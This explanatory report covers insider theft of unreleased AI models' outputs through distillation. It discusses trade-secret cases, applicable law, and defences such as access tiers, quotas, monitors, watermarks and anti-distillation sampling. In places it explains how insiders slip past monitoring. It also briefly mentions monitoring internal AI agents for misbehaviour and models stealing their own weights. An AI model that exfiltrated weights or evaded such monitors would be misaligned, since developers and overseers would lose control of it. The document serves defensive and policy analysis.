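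The incident is also hard to classify as either insider access or a compromised account. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* describes the contractor's credentials as compromised. But if the contractor belonged to the group, as Fortune and SiliconANGLE report, then an insider shared access with outsiders.

### Files taken from Google and xAI

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. He took thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology, and in 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

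On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He also imposed a fine, which Miller puts at $2,500 and Business Today (2026) puts at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

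Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential material from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and that he renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. That day he also received the last proceeds from selling about $7 million of company stock. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he admitted this copying in writing and in meetings, with his lawyer present.

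xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025, and within a week the court issued a temporary restraining order. It barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its material, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that he also faced a criminal investigation. A separate suit against OpenAI failed. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 and again on 15 June, the second time without permission to amend. The ruling did not decide the case against Li. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) mentions neither a judgment against him nor a criminal charge.

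Both men worked on the systems behind the models and had access to files describing those systems. Ding's documents were about chips and supercomputing. xAI's complaint lists weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts among the company's trade secrets, but not the text its models produce. The cases therefore show how courts treat an employee who removes confidential files, but do not settle whether a file of model answers is confidential in the same way.

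### Whether a secret model's answers can be trade secrets

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and the information has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* finds no published decision that applies this test to distillation.

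The law permits reverse engineering, which is the developer's main difficulty when a model is on public sale. A competitor may buy a product, study it and build its own version, and a paying customer who queries a model seems to be doing something similar. An insider can hardly make this argument about an unreleased model, because nobody can buy it.

The developer still has to identify the trade secret. A single answer will rarely qualify. For example, anyone can work out that 221 is 13 × 17 without the model. A large collection of answers is more likely to qualify. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation even though no single quote was secret. The law firm Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily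 apply this reasoning to adversarial distillation. An unreleased model's answers would make a stronger case than the quotes did because the answers were never public.

The developer could instead claim that the secret is the ability the model has learned, and that the model's answers are only the means of taking it. This describes the loss more accurately but is harder to prove. Student models trained on answers alone often gain little, so the developer would have to show which ability passed to the copy. Law professor John Villasenor, quoted by Beck Reed Riden, warns that a company cannot simply claim whatever its algorithm does as a secret when it does not know how the algorithm works.

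A claim based on the secrecy of a model's ordinary answers also weakens after release, because customers can ask the same questions and the answers become much easier to obtain. Raw reasoning traces and the outputs of helpful-only versions stay secret for longer. An insider who took answers before release would still have taken them while they were secret, but the developer might recover less if the model went on sale a few weeks later.

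### Whether broad internal access weakens the claim

The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US states' laws, gives three examples of reasonable measures to protect a secret: telling employees that it exists, limiting access to people who need it, and controlling entry to the plant. The comment adds that courts do not require extreme or unduly expensive precautions. A developer whose engineers all use an unreleased model for their work can argue that they all need access and have each promised confidentiality. Ding's theft convictions show that material an engineer can open at work may still be a trade secret.

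The number of users is therefore unlikely to defeat a claim by itself. A defendant would have a stronger argument by showing that the developer gave access to people who did not need the model, or never told staff that its answers were confidential. The Mythos incident would help such a defendant if, as reported, outsiders guessed the model's location and used it for at least two weeks.

The measures also have to protect the information in dispute. xAI's complaint lists background checks, security training, encrypted devices and signed agreements, all of which would apply to outputs as well as files. Two-party control over a model's weights would be little evidence that the developer had tried to keep the model's outputs secret. If staff could freely paste those outputs into public documents, strong protection for the weights might even suggest that the company considered only the weights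 valuable.

### Employment agreements and customer terms

A developer's staff have usually signed an agreement that restricts far more than customer terms do, so the developer may not need trade-secret law against them. The table compares the restrictions on outside customers with those in the agreement xAI required Li to sign.

| | Customer terms | xAI's employment agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Broad, with listed exceptions | Only what the job requires or an officer authorises |
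| Training a rival model | OpenAI bans using outputs for "imitation frontier AI models"; Anthropic has similar limits | Falls under the general ban on outside use |
| Hidden reasoning | OpenAI has banned attempts to extract it since November 2026 | Falls under the general ban if confidential |
| On leaving | The customer loses access | The employee must return all copies and delete any on personal systems |
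| Checking | The developer can examine use of its service | xAI may ask to inspect the employee's own systems |

xAI's definition of confidential information is wide enough to include outputs without naming them. It covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage, and an unreleased model's answers fit that description well. xAI would not have to show that anyone trained a model, because passing the answers to an outsider would already be a breach.

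OpenAI's November policy fits insiders poorly, because an employee whose internal tool displays full traces has nothing to extract. The employee does wrong by misusing the text afterwards, which a duty of confidentiality covers directly.

Contract law has practical limits. Contractors may have signed with a vendor instead of the developer, so the developer has to rely on the terms between the two companies. A court order to delete files may also come too late. The order against Li came within six weeks of the alleged copying, but a buyer could fine-tune a model on stolen answers in less time, and deleting the answers would not undo the training.

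### What criminal law reaches when the access was authorised

An insider who is allowed to see a trade secret can still be guilty of stealing it. The federal theft statute covers anyone who copies or sends a trade secret without authorisation, intending to benefit someone other than the owner and knowing or intending that this will harm the owner. It also covers attempts, so prosecutors could bring charges before a student model exists. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

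A 2012 change to the statute matters for models that stay inside a company. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, took source code for the bank's trading system. An appeals court reversed his conviction because the bank used the system only internally, and the law then covered only products made for or placed in interstate commerce. Congress responded by extending the law to products and services "used in or intended for use in" such commerce. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff use to build products for sale, probably meets the new wording, but no court has ruled on this for an AI model.

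Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, but prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. Ding had founded a company in China and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme, but this was not enough to prove it. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An employee who sold outputs to a private Chinese laboratory would more likely face only theft charges. An employee coerced by a foreign intelligence service would know who benefited, but might plead duress.

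The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-misuse law, is less useful against authorised users. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not violate the Act when he looked up a licence plate in an official database in return for money, because he was allowed to use the database. The Act applies when people obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. By that reasoning, an employee who queries a model they are permitted to use does not break this law by saving the answers for a competitor.

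The result changes if the employee opens a restricted checkpoint or a store of colleagues' transcripts, or if an outsider with no permission uses a stolen account. In the Mythos case, the forum members who did not work for the contractor would be in a weaker position than the one who did. The Supreme Court left open whether a written policy, such as a rule in a staff handbook, is enough to put something off limits or whether there must be a technical barrier.

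California's computer-crime statute, which xAI also invoked against Li, goes further. It punishes people who knowingly access a computer and take or copy data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a federal appeals court read this to include someone who logs in with a valid password and then misuses the data. The statute exempts acts within the scope of a person's job, so a defendant could argue that generating the outputs was ordinary work, but it would be much harder to argue this about sending them to a competitor.

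### Holding the buyer responsible

A company that receives stolen outputs is liable under federal trade-secret law if it knew, or had reason to know, how the seller got them. A buyer who knows that the text comes from an unreleased model can hardly claim it thought the sale was legitimate. But an insider could pass the stolen text off as output from a released model, and resellers already trade in such output.

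The developer must also connect the buyer to the theft. Lin found that xAI had described what its former employees did before joining OpenAI but not what OpenAI did, and that asking a candidate about past work is routine. xAI's early success against Li made this harder, because he never started at OpenAI and xAI therefore could not argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took.

If a buyer trained on stolen answers, the developer would have to prove it from outside. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars, the court accepted indirect evidence. A rival had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after WeRide's former hardware chief left, which an expert considered impossible without the stolen code. AI developers improve their models so often that a sudden gain proves much less. A buyer could also say that it used the answers only to check its own model. Elon Musk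 gave a similar explanation in court in 2026 after admitting that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

An employee may be able to help a competitor copy a model without taking any files. The law firm Beck Reed Riden gives the example of an engineer who knows which questions best bring out a model's distinctive abilities, joins a competitor, and directs its distillation of that model. The firm thinks this knowledge could be a trade secret. The former employer would have no transfer of outputs to trace, and would have to distinguish the secret from the general skill that an engineer is free to take to a new job.

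## Controls on internal accounts and on the outputs themselves

A court order cannot undo training on stolen answers, so a developer has to prevent most of the loss before the text leaves the company. It can limit who queries an unreleased model and how much they generate, review unusual use, and restrict where the results may go. It can also alter the text to make copies traceable or less useful for training a student model. Developers publish little about how they apply such controls to their own staff. Delaney and colleagues think developers should give the details only to regulators, in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use those details as a guide. Outsiders therefore have few records of these controls in use and have to judge most of them by how they are designed to work.

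### Access to the newest models

The simplest control is to give fewer people access. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count separately the staff and contractors who can query a model, who can fine-tune it, who can access its weights, and who can use versions with weaker safety filters. To cover extraction through outputs, a developer would also have to count the people who can see raw reasoning traces and log-probabilities. The table shows one way to divide these permissions.

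| Permission | Who would normally need it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from released models | Nearly all staff | On |
| Answers from an unreleased model | Teams that test it or build on it | Off at first, then wider |
| Raw reasoning traces | People who train the model or investigate its behaviour | Off, granted by project |
| Log-probabilities | Some training and evaluation researchers | Off, granted by project |
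| Helpful-only versions | Testers of dangerous capabilities | Off, granted to named people |

An engineer who uses an unreleased model to write code can usually manage with the reasoning summary that customers get. Restrictions on who can see raw traces also have to cover stored transcripts, or an employee without permission could read the traces in a colleague's records.

A new model's answers lose value to a competitor over time, so limiting access to a small group at first and widening it gradually gives much of the protection of keeping the group small, with much less inconvenience.

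Access rules affect the four kinds of insider differently. Requiring a company laptop and a physical security key to log in would stop most outsiders who have stolen a password, and might have stopped the forum members who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials. It would not stop a dishonest employee who has been given both.

### Quotas and approval for bulk generation

Suppose an AI developer gives each person a quota of 5 million output tokens a week. The 43 developers in the TraceLab data averaged 4.3 million each in about eight months, so people who work as they do would never notice the limit. Collecting the 4-billion-token data set from the earlier example would take 15 years at the full quota. But a person could collect a thousand traces of R1's average length, or 8.8 million tokens, in two weeks. No practical quota prevents a theft that small, which is another reason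 to control raw traces through permissions.

Some legitimate work needs far more than the personal quota. If output made up the same share of tokens as in TraceLab, OpenAI's heaviest user generated about 710 million output tokens in the record week, 142 times the quota. A project quota can cover such work while the person's own quota stays low. The project has an owner, a stated purpose and a place to store the results.

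Requiring a second person's approval is impractical for single queries but reasonable for bulk jobs. The approver could check where the questions come from, which model will answer them, how much text the job will produce, where the text will go and when the team will delete it. The threshold for approval should apply to a running total, so that many small jobs count together. But an approver who receives ten requests a day from trusted colleagues will soon approve them by habit, so the largest jobs probably need a reviewer from outside the team.

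Delaney and colleagues list rate limits, multi-party authorisation and data loss prevention (software that checks for sensitive material leaving the company) among the controls a developer should report. It is not publicly known whether any developer applies all three to ordinary queries.

### Testing the outside signals on internal traffic

Developers have learned to recognise distillation by customers. Anthropic described hundreds of coordinated accounts sending variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI adds new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and heavy traffic from cheap subscriptions. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists two more signals from the advisory, accounts that run day and night and accounts that log in from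 several network addresses. The table compares each signal with the normal traffic of an AI company.

| Signal | Ordinary cause inside the company | What would still be unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum usage from the first day | A new employee takes over a running data pipeline | Heavy use by someone whose projects don't need it |
| Use around the clock | Agents work overnight | A login from a device the person has never used |
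| Repetitive prompts | Synthetic data generation and test runs | A template that matches no registered job |
| Coordinated accounts | One team's agents start together | Matching traffic from people who don't work together |
| Several network addresses | A laptop, a server and a cluster of agents | An address outside the company's networks |
| Too much use for the subscription | None, because staff have no subscription | Use far above the project's quota |

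Signals based on volume or repetition lose most of their value on internal accounts. Paganini warns that even on customer accounts, many developers working at once in a legitimate company could trigger false positives. This problem is most extreme with an AI developer's own research staff. Looking for coordination between accounts also doesn't help detect a lone insider, who has one account and no reason to open a second.

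The developer knows who its internal users are, which gives it a great advantage over monitoring customers. An internal login identifies the employee, and the company also knows that person's job, manager and current projects. The right-hand column of the table depends almost entirely on that knowledge. To use it, the developer has to tie every query to a person and a project, including queries that an agent sends hours after the person who started it has gone home. A reviewer, or a model acting as one, can then check whether the questions fit the project's purpose and ask for an explanation if they don't, as with 800,000 graduate-level chemistry questions logged under a billing software project.

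Classifiers that detect attempts to draw out a model's hidden reasoning might work better on internal accounts than on external ones. Employees with permission to see raw traces have no need to make such requests, so there is reason to question anyone who does, apart from staff who test the safeguards.

Monitoring also needs testing. Charnock and colleagues note that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Those systems mainly monitor models for misbehavior. Delaney and colleagues recommend similar tests for threats from human insiders, including insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service.

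### Thirty false alarms a week

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when almost everyone is innocent. Take a company with 3,000 accounts, one of them malicious, and a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts each week. It raises about 30 false alarms a week. If it also has an 80% chance of flagging the malicious account, the probability that a given alarm is genuine is roughly

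0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01 × 2,999) = 2.6%

Even a monitor that never missed the malicious account would reach only 3.2%. The next table shows what improves the odds.

| Arrangement | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 accounts, 1% false-alarm rate | 30 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 accounts, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 3 | 21% |
| 300 accounts, 1% false-alarm rate | 3 | 21% |
| 3,000 accounts, 1% rate, and a second independent check | 1.5 | 30% |

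The third row applies only if the malicious account is still among the 300 with access, which the restriction also makes less likely. Cutting access to a tenth helps the monitoring as much as cutting the detector's errors to a tenth, and is probably much easier. In the last row, the second check clears 95% of the innocent accounts and leaves the malicious one flagged 80% of the time.

Thirty alarms a week, at two hours each, take 60 hours to investigate, which is more than one full-time investigator can manage. That is about 1,560 alarms a year. If the errors fell at random, each innocent employee would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in that year. In practice, they would fall repeatedly on the same few people whose jobs involve generating data. Investigators would learn to dismiss alarms about those people, and a dishonest employee with the best opportunity is likely to be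 one of them. In most weeks, most companies will also have no malicious account, so every alarm they investigate will be false.

An alarm this unreliable justifies a quick check for a registered job that explains the traffic, but not suspending someone's account, let alone accusing them. The second check has to use different information from the first, because a large synthetic data job will set off every detector that measures volume. The best second check is to look for evidence that the text is going somewhere it should not, since thousands of employees may generate data in bulk but few have reason to send it out of the company.

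### Moving generated data

Limits on file size protect text poorly because a thousand traces fit into 35 MB. Controlling where the data can go is more promising. A developer can keep generated data sets in project storage, let staff train and test on them there, and require approval to copy them to a laptop or an outside service.

A developer can also check the content of outgoing files. If it logs every exchange with the model, it already has a copy of everything an insider could take through queries, and software can compare outgoing files with that record. Some matches are innocent, since staff send out model-written emails and code every day. The developer can distinguish these from extraction by the amount of matching text, since an email may contain a few hundred words from a model, while a thousand long traces contain about 6.6 million words. The software cannot read encrypted files,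 so the developer would have to treat any large encrypted transfer as a reason for review.

These measures assume an insider who wants to succeed, but a coerced employee may not want to. Delaney and colleagues suggest training staff to recognise coercion and phishing, and giving those who think someone is targeting them a confidential way to report it. Being able to report in confidence may help a coerced employee more than any detector would.

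### Watermarks that a student inherits

If the text gets out anyway, a watermark may help the developer prove it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes the common "green list" method. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select part of the vocabulary as green. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly before choosing the next token. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

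The table uses the earlier sentence "She poured the tea into a". In this example, the key makes "mug" and "bowl" green, so the software adds 1 to their scores.

| Next word | Green | Teacher | Watermarked teacher | Xu and colleagues' adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | No | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| mug | Yes | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.18 |
| glass | No | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| bowl | Yes | 0.04 | 0.07 | +0.06 |
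| shoe | No | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The watermark raises the chance of a green word from 29% to 53%. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up a weaker form of the same preference. A watermark this strong also has a visible drawback, because it makes the teacher model write "mug" more often than "cup".

Xu and colleagues reduce that cost by choosing which green words to favour. They use a stand-in model to estimate how a student would respond, and adjust the score of each token t by a multiple of

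Δₜ = qₜ × (gₜ − L)

where qₜ is the stand-in's probability for the token, gₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and L is the stand-in's total probability for green tokens. The last column of the table uses the student from the earlier tea example as the stand-in, which makes L equal to 0.40. "Mug" gets three times the boost of "bowl", because the student already considers it likely and will learn the preference more readily.

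To test a suspect model, the developer gives it n different pieces of text and measures the average probability G that its next token is green. An innocent model should average γ, the share of the vocabulary that is green. The probability that an innocent model scores at least as high as G is at most

p = exp(−2n(G − γ)²)

If γ is 0.25 and the suspect model scores 0.27, the p-value is 0.45 with a thousand pieces of text, which proves nothing, and 0.0003 with ten thousand. In an experiment on school mathematics, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the ordinary green list gave a p-value of 0.09 and the new method 0.01. The new result is better but still weak evidence, because a developer that tested a hundred innocent models at that standard would expect to wrongly flag about one.

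Other experiments in 2026 confirm that watermarks pass to student models. *TextSeal* (2026) found that all three watermarks it tested transferred. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a student was trained on 40,000 texts from a watermarked teacher, and the detector flagged about 80% of the student's texts, compared with about 1.4% for a student of an unmarked teacher. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports a watermark carried in a model's scores instead of its text, so it could help detect an insider who uses the model as a grader. That watermark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate removal weakened it.

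Watermarking does not prevent copying. *Watermark Basins* (2026) found that student models performed equally well on two mathematics tests whether or not their teachers were watermarked.

Watermarks are already in commercial use for a different purpose, labelling AI output. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 mark their text from the first day, under a European code on such labelling. Android Authority reports that Anthropic's key can only estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text, and that the mark is weaker in short or factual passages, where the model has less choice of words. Code and mathematics, which copiers want most, also often leave little choice.

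### Fingerprints tied to one account

A developer could watermark its models' text with a different key for each account or project, then test a suspect model against all the keys. With a single shared key, the test could show that a rival trained on the developer's text, but not who supplied it.

With 3,000 keys and a threshold of 0.01, an innocent model would match about 30 keys by chance. To correct for this, the developer would need a threshold 3,000 times stricter. By the formula above, that raises the amount of text needed to detect a student with a two-percentage-point preference for green tokens only from about 5,800 pieces to 15,800. Dilution is a bigger problem. If the stolen text is a small part of the buyer's training data and the preference shrinks to 0.2 points, both numbers grow a hundredfold.

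Another kind of fingerprint is a planted fact. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) rewrites reasoning traces to include an arbitrary association, such as a meaningless variable with a fixed value. A student model trained on the traces tends to complete the association when asked. In most of the cases tested, five questions were enough to identify such a model. Planting a different fact for each account would also identify the account the traces came from, but a buyer who read the files closely might notice the planted fact.

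A developer needs fingerprints only when it has nothing but a suspect model to examine. If it recovers the stolen file, it can look the text up in its logs to find the account and the date. A developer with complete logs is therefore in a stronger position, even without fingerprints, than one with fingerprints but patchy logs.

### Making text a poor teacher

Some defences are meant to spoil a model's output for training while keeping it useful to read. In Jiang's test of nine such defences, only one reduced the student model's mathematics score by much. The table shows the strongest version of each type and how much it damaged the teacher model's own answers.

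| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, MT-Bench | Drop in teacher's own MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 8.20 | – |
| Another model paraphrases each answer | 69.4% | 8.41 | 8% |
| 30% of answers are deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Answers stop after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Final answers only | 31.4% | 7.74 | 84% |

The defence that worked, removing the teacher's step-by-step working, also cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang concludes that the other defences are largely ineffective. A real copier would probably overcome them even more easily, because the simulated one asked each question only once and trained on every answer without checking it. The defences might work better against a student from a different model family.

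Antidistillation sampling, a 2025 method, uses a stand-in student model to estimate which tokens would most harm a copy trained on them, and makes the teacher choose those tokens more often. Libon and colleagues found that it cut the student's accuracy by between a few per cent and about 40%, depending on the query budget and interface they assumed the copier had. The 40% cut came with a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy. An insider with unmetered access is close to the least favourable case for the defender.

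*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, LADS, that avoids that drawback by leaving every answer's quality unchanged. When a model picks a token at random, the software generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. LADS sorts questions into groups by meaning, counts how many each account has asked in each group, and derives the seed from the group and the count. Two accounts that each ask their third question about quadratic equations get the same seed, and so tend to get similar answers. A person using one account sees nothing odd, because the seed changes with every question, but a copier who spreads similar questions over many accounts collects near-duplicate answers.

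In the simplest version of the theory, when K accounts each make T queries, the student's sampling error is proportional to 1/√(KT) under normal sampling and 1/√T under LADS. With 50 accounts, the error is about seven times as large under LADS as under normal sampling. The experiments used Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher and ten wordings of each question, and the seeds matched 70% of the time.

| Student | Test | Before training | After normal sampling | After LADS |
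|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still kept between 56% and 81% of their gains. LADS is even weaker against an insider, who has a single account. When K is 1, the two error terms are identical, so LADS leaves that account's answers unchanged.

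### Which changes suit staff

Covertly degrading answers is unsuitable for internal accounts, because employees need accurate answers more than customers do: the company builds on them. The agencies' advisory recommends subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. According to CyberInsider, this applies to high-confidence cases, and according to Paganini, providers would not tell the users. Inside a company with the alarm rates above, about 30 innocent employees a week would get worse answers without knowing it. Some would be measuring whether a new model can help make a biological weapon, and a degraded model might look safer than it is. Others would be generating training data, and the errors would pass into the next model.

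LADS does less damage but would still disrupt research. Diao and colleagues warn that it would give less varied samples to legitimate groups that run large evaluations from many accounts, and they suggest a separate route for these groups. AI developers run such evaluations every day, so much of their traffic would take that route.

Watermarking is best suited to staff use, but it has a drawback there that it doesn't have with customers. Developers train new models on text from their current ones. If that text is watermarked, the new model may learn the watermark and reproduce it in everything it writes for customers. A rival's model trained only on the public model's answers could then test positive for the internal key. Leaving synthetic training data unmarked would solve this, but that is the data an insider would most want to copy. Using a new key for each project would at least show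 which project a watermark came from. For most developers, complete logs are a better investment than watermarks, which can supplement the logs for text that people will read rather than train on.

### The cost to research and safety work

Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that staff became four times as productive, on average, with Mythos Preview. Even if the true gain is half that, keeping an engineer off the newest model for six weeks means losing a lot of work, and the teams left out will press for exceptions. Requiring approval for bulk jobs holds up less work if approval takes an hour, but much more if it takes three days. Logging takes almost no staff time.

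Badly drawn rules hurt safety work most, because safety teams need raw traces and helpful-only versions, often in large samples at short notice. Standing permission for these teams, with full logging, would avoid most of the delay, but it concentrates the most valuable access in a small group that the company must trust. Limiting who can read raw traces also reduces the number of people who might notice something wrong with a model.

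Logs that record each employee's purpose could expose whistleblowers. An employee who suspects that the company is hiding a safety problem may query the model to confirm it, and the log would show their manager what they were looking for. California law protects some AI staff who report catastrophic risks, but few will feel protected if the people they are reporting on control the logs. A developer could put a security team outside the research hierarchy in control of the logs and record who reads them.

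### What frameworks and laws require

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known security standard for AI developers. The standard has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
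| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations |

Level 3 covers insiders, but an insider working for a foreign state would call for level 4 or 5. The levels are voluntary and concern model weights, so a company could in principle reach level 3 while leaving every engineer free to export a model's answers.

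Developers' frameworks differ in how far they cover insiders. Anthropic's standard leaves out sophisticated insiders, and Delaney and colleagues quote the company's reason, that defending against them would require more security investment than it had achieved. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's framework includes measures for high-stakes internal use, but these are meant for models that might undermine human control.

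Three sets of rules now cover internal use: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two state laws have nearly the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. The EU code binds only developers that have signed it, and others must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
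| Internal use | Publish how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from it | Describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models |
| Insiders | No separate duty in the internal-use provisions | Protect against insider threats, including models that steal their own weights |
| Regular reports | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Model report to the EU's AI Office, with all security measures |
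| Serious incidents | SB 53: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

None of these provisions mentions copying a model through its outputs. The American laws deal with catastrophic risk. In California, this means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, for example through a model's help with weapons. Stolen coding answers would probably fall outside that definition, but a helpful-only model's answers on virology might not. The laws also require developers to describe their precautions and follow them but, as Delaney and colleagues point out, set no minimum standard for those precautions. It is uncertain whether the AI Act itself, as opposed to the code, covers internal use.

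Regulators could still learn a good deal from the reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of who has access and which uses the company prohibits, and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. The annex that Delaney and colleagues propose would cover how many people have each level of access, whether the company logs every interaction and whether anyone looks for unusual patterns. To assess extraction, a regulator would also need to know how many accounts can display raw reasoning traces and how much generated text one account can move out of the company in a day without a second person's approval.
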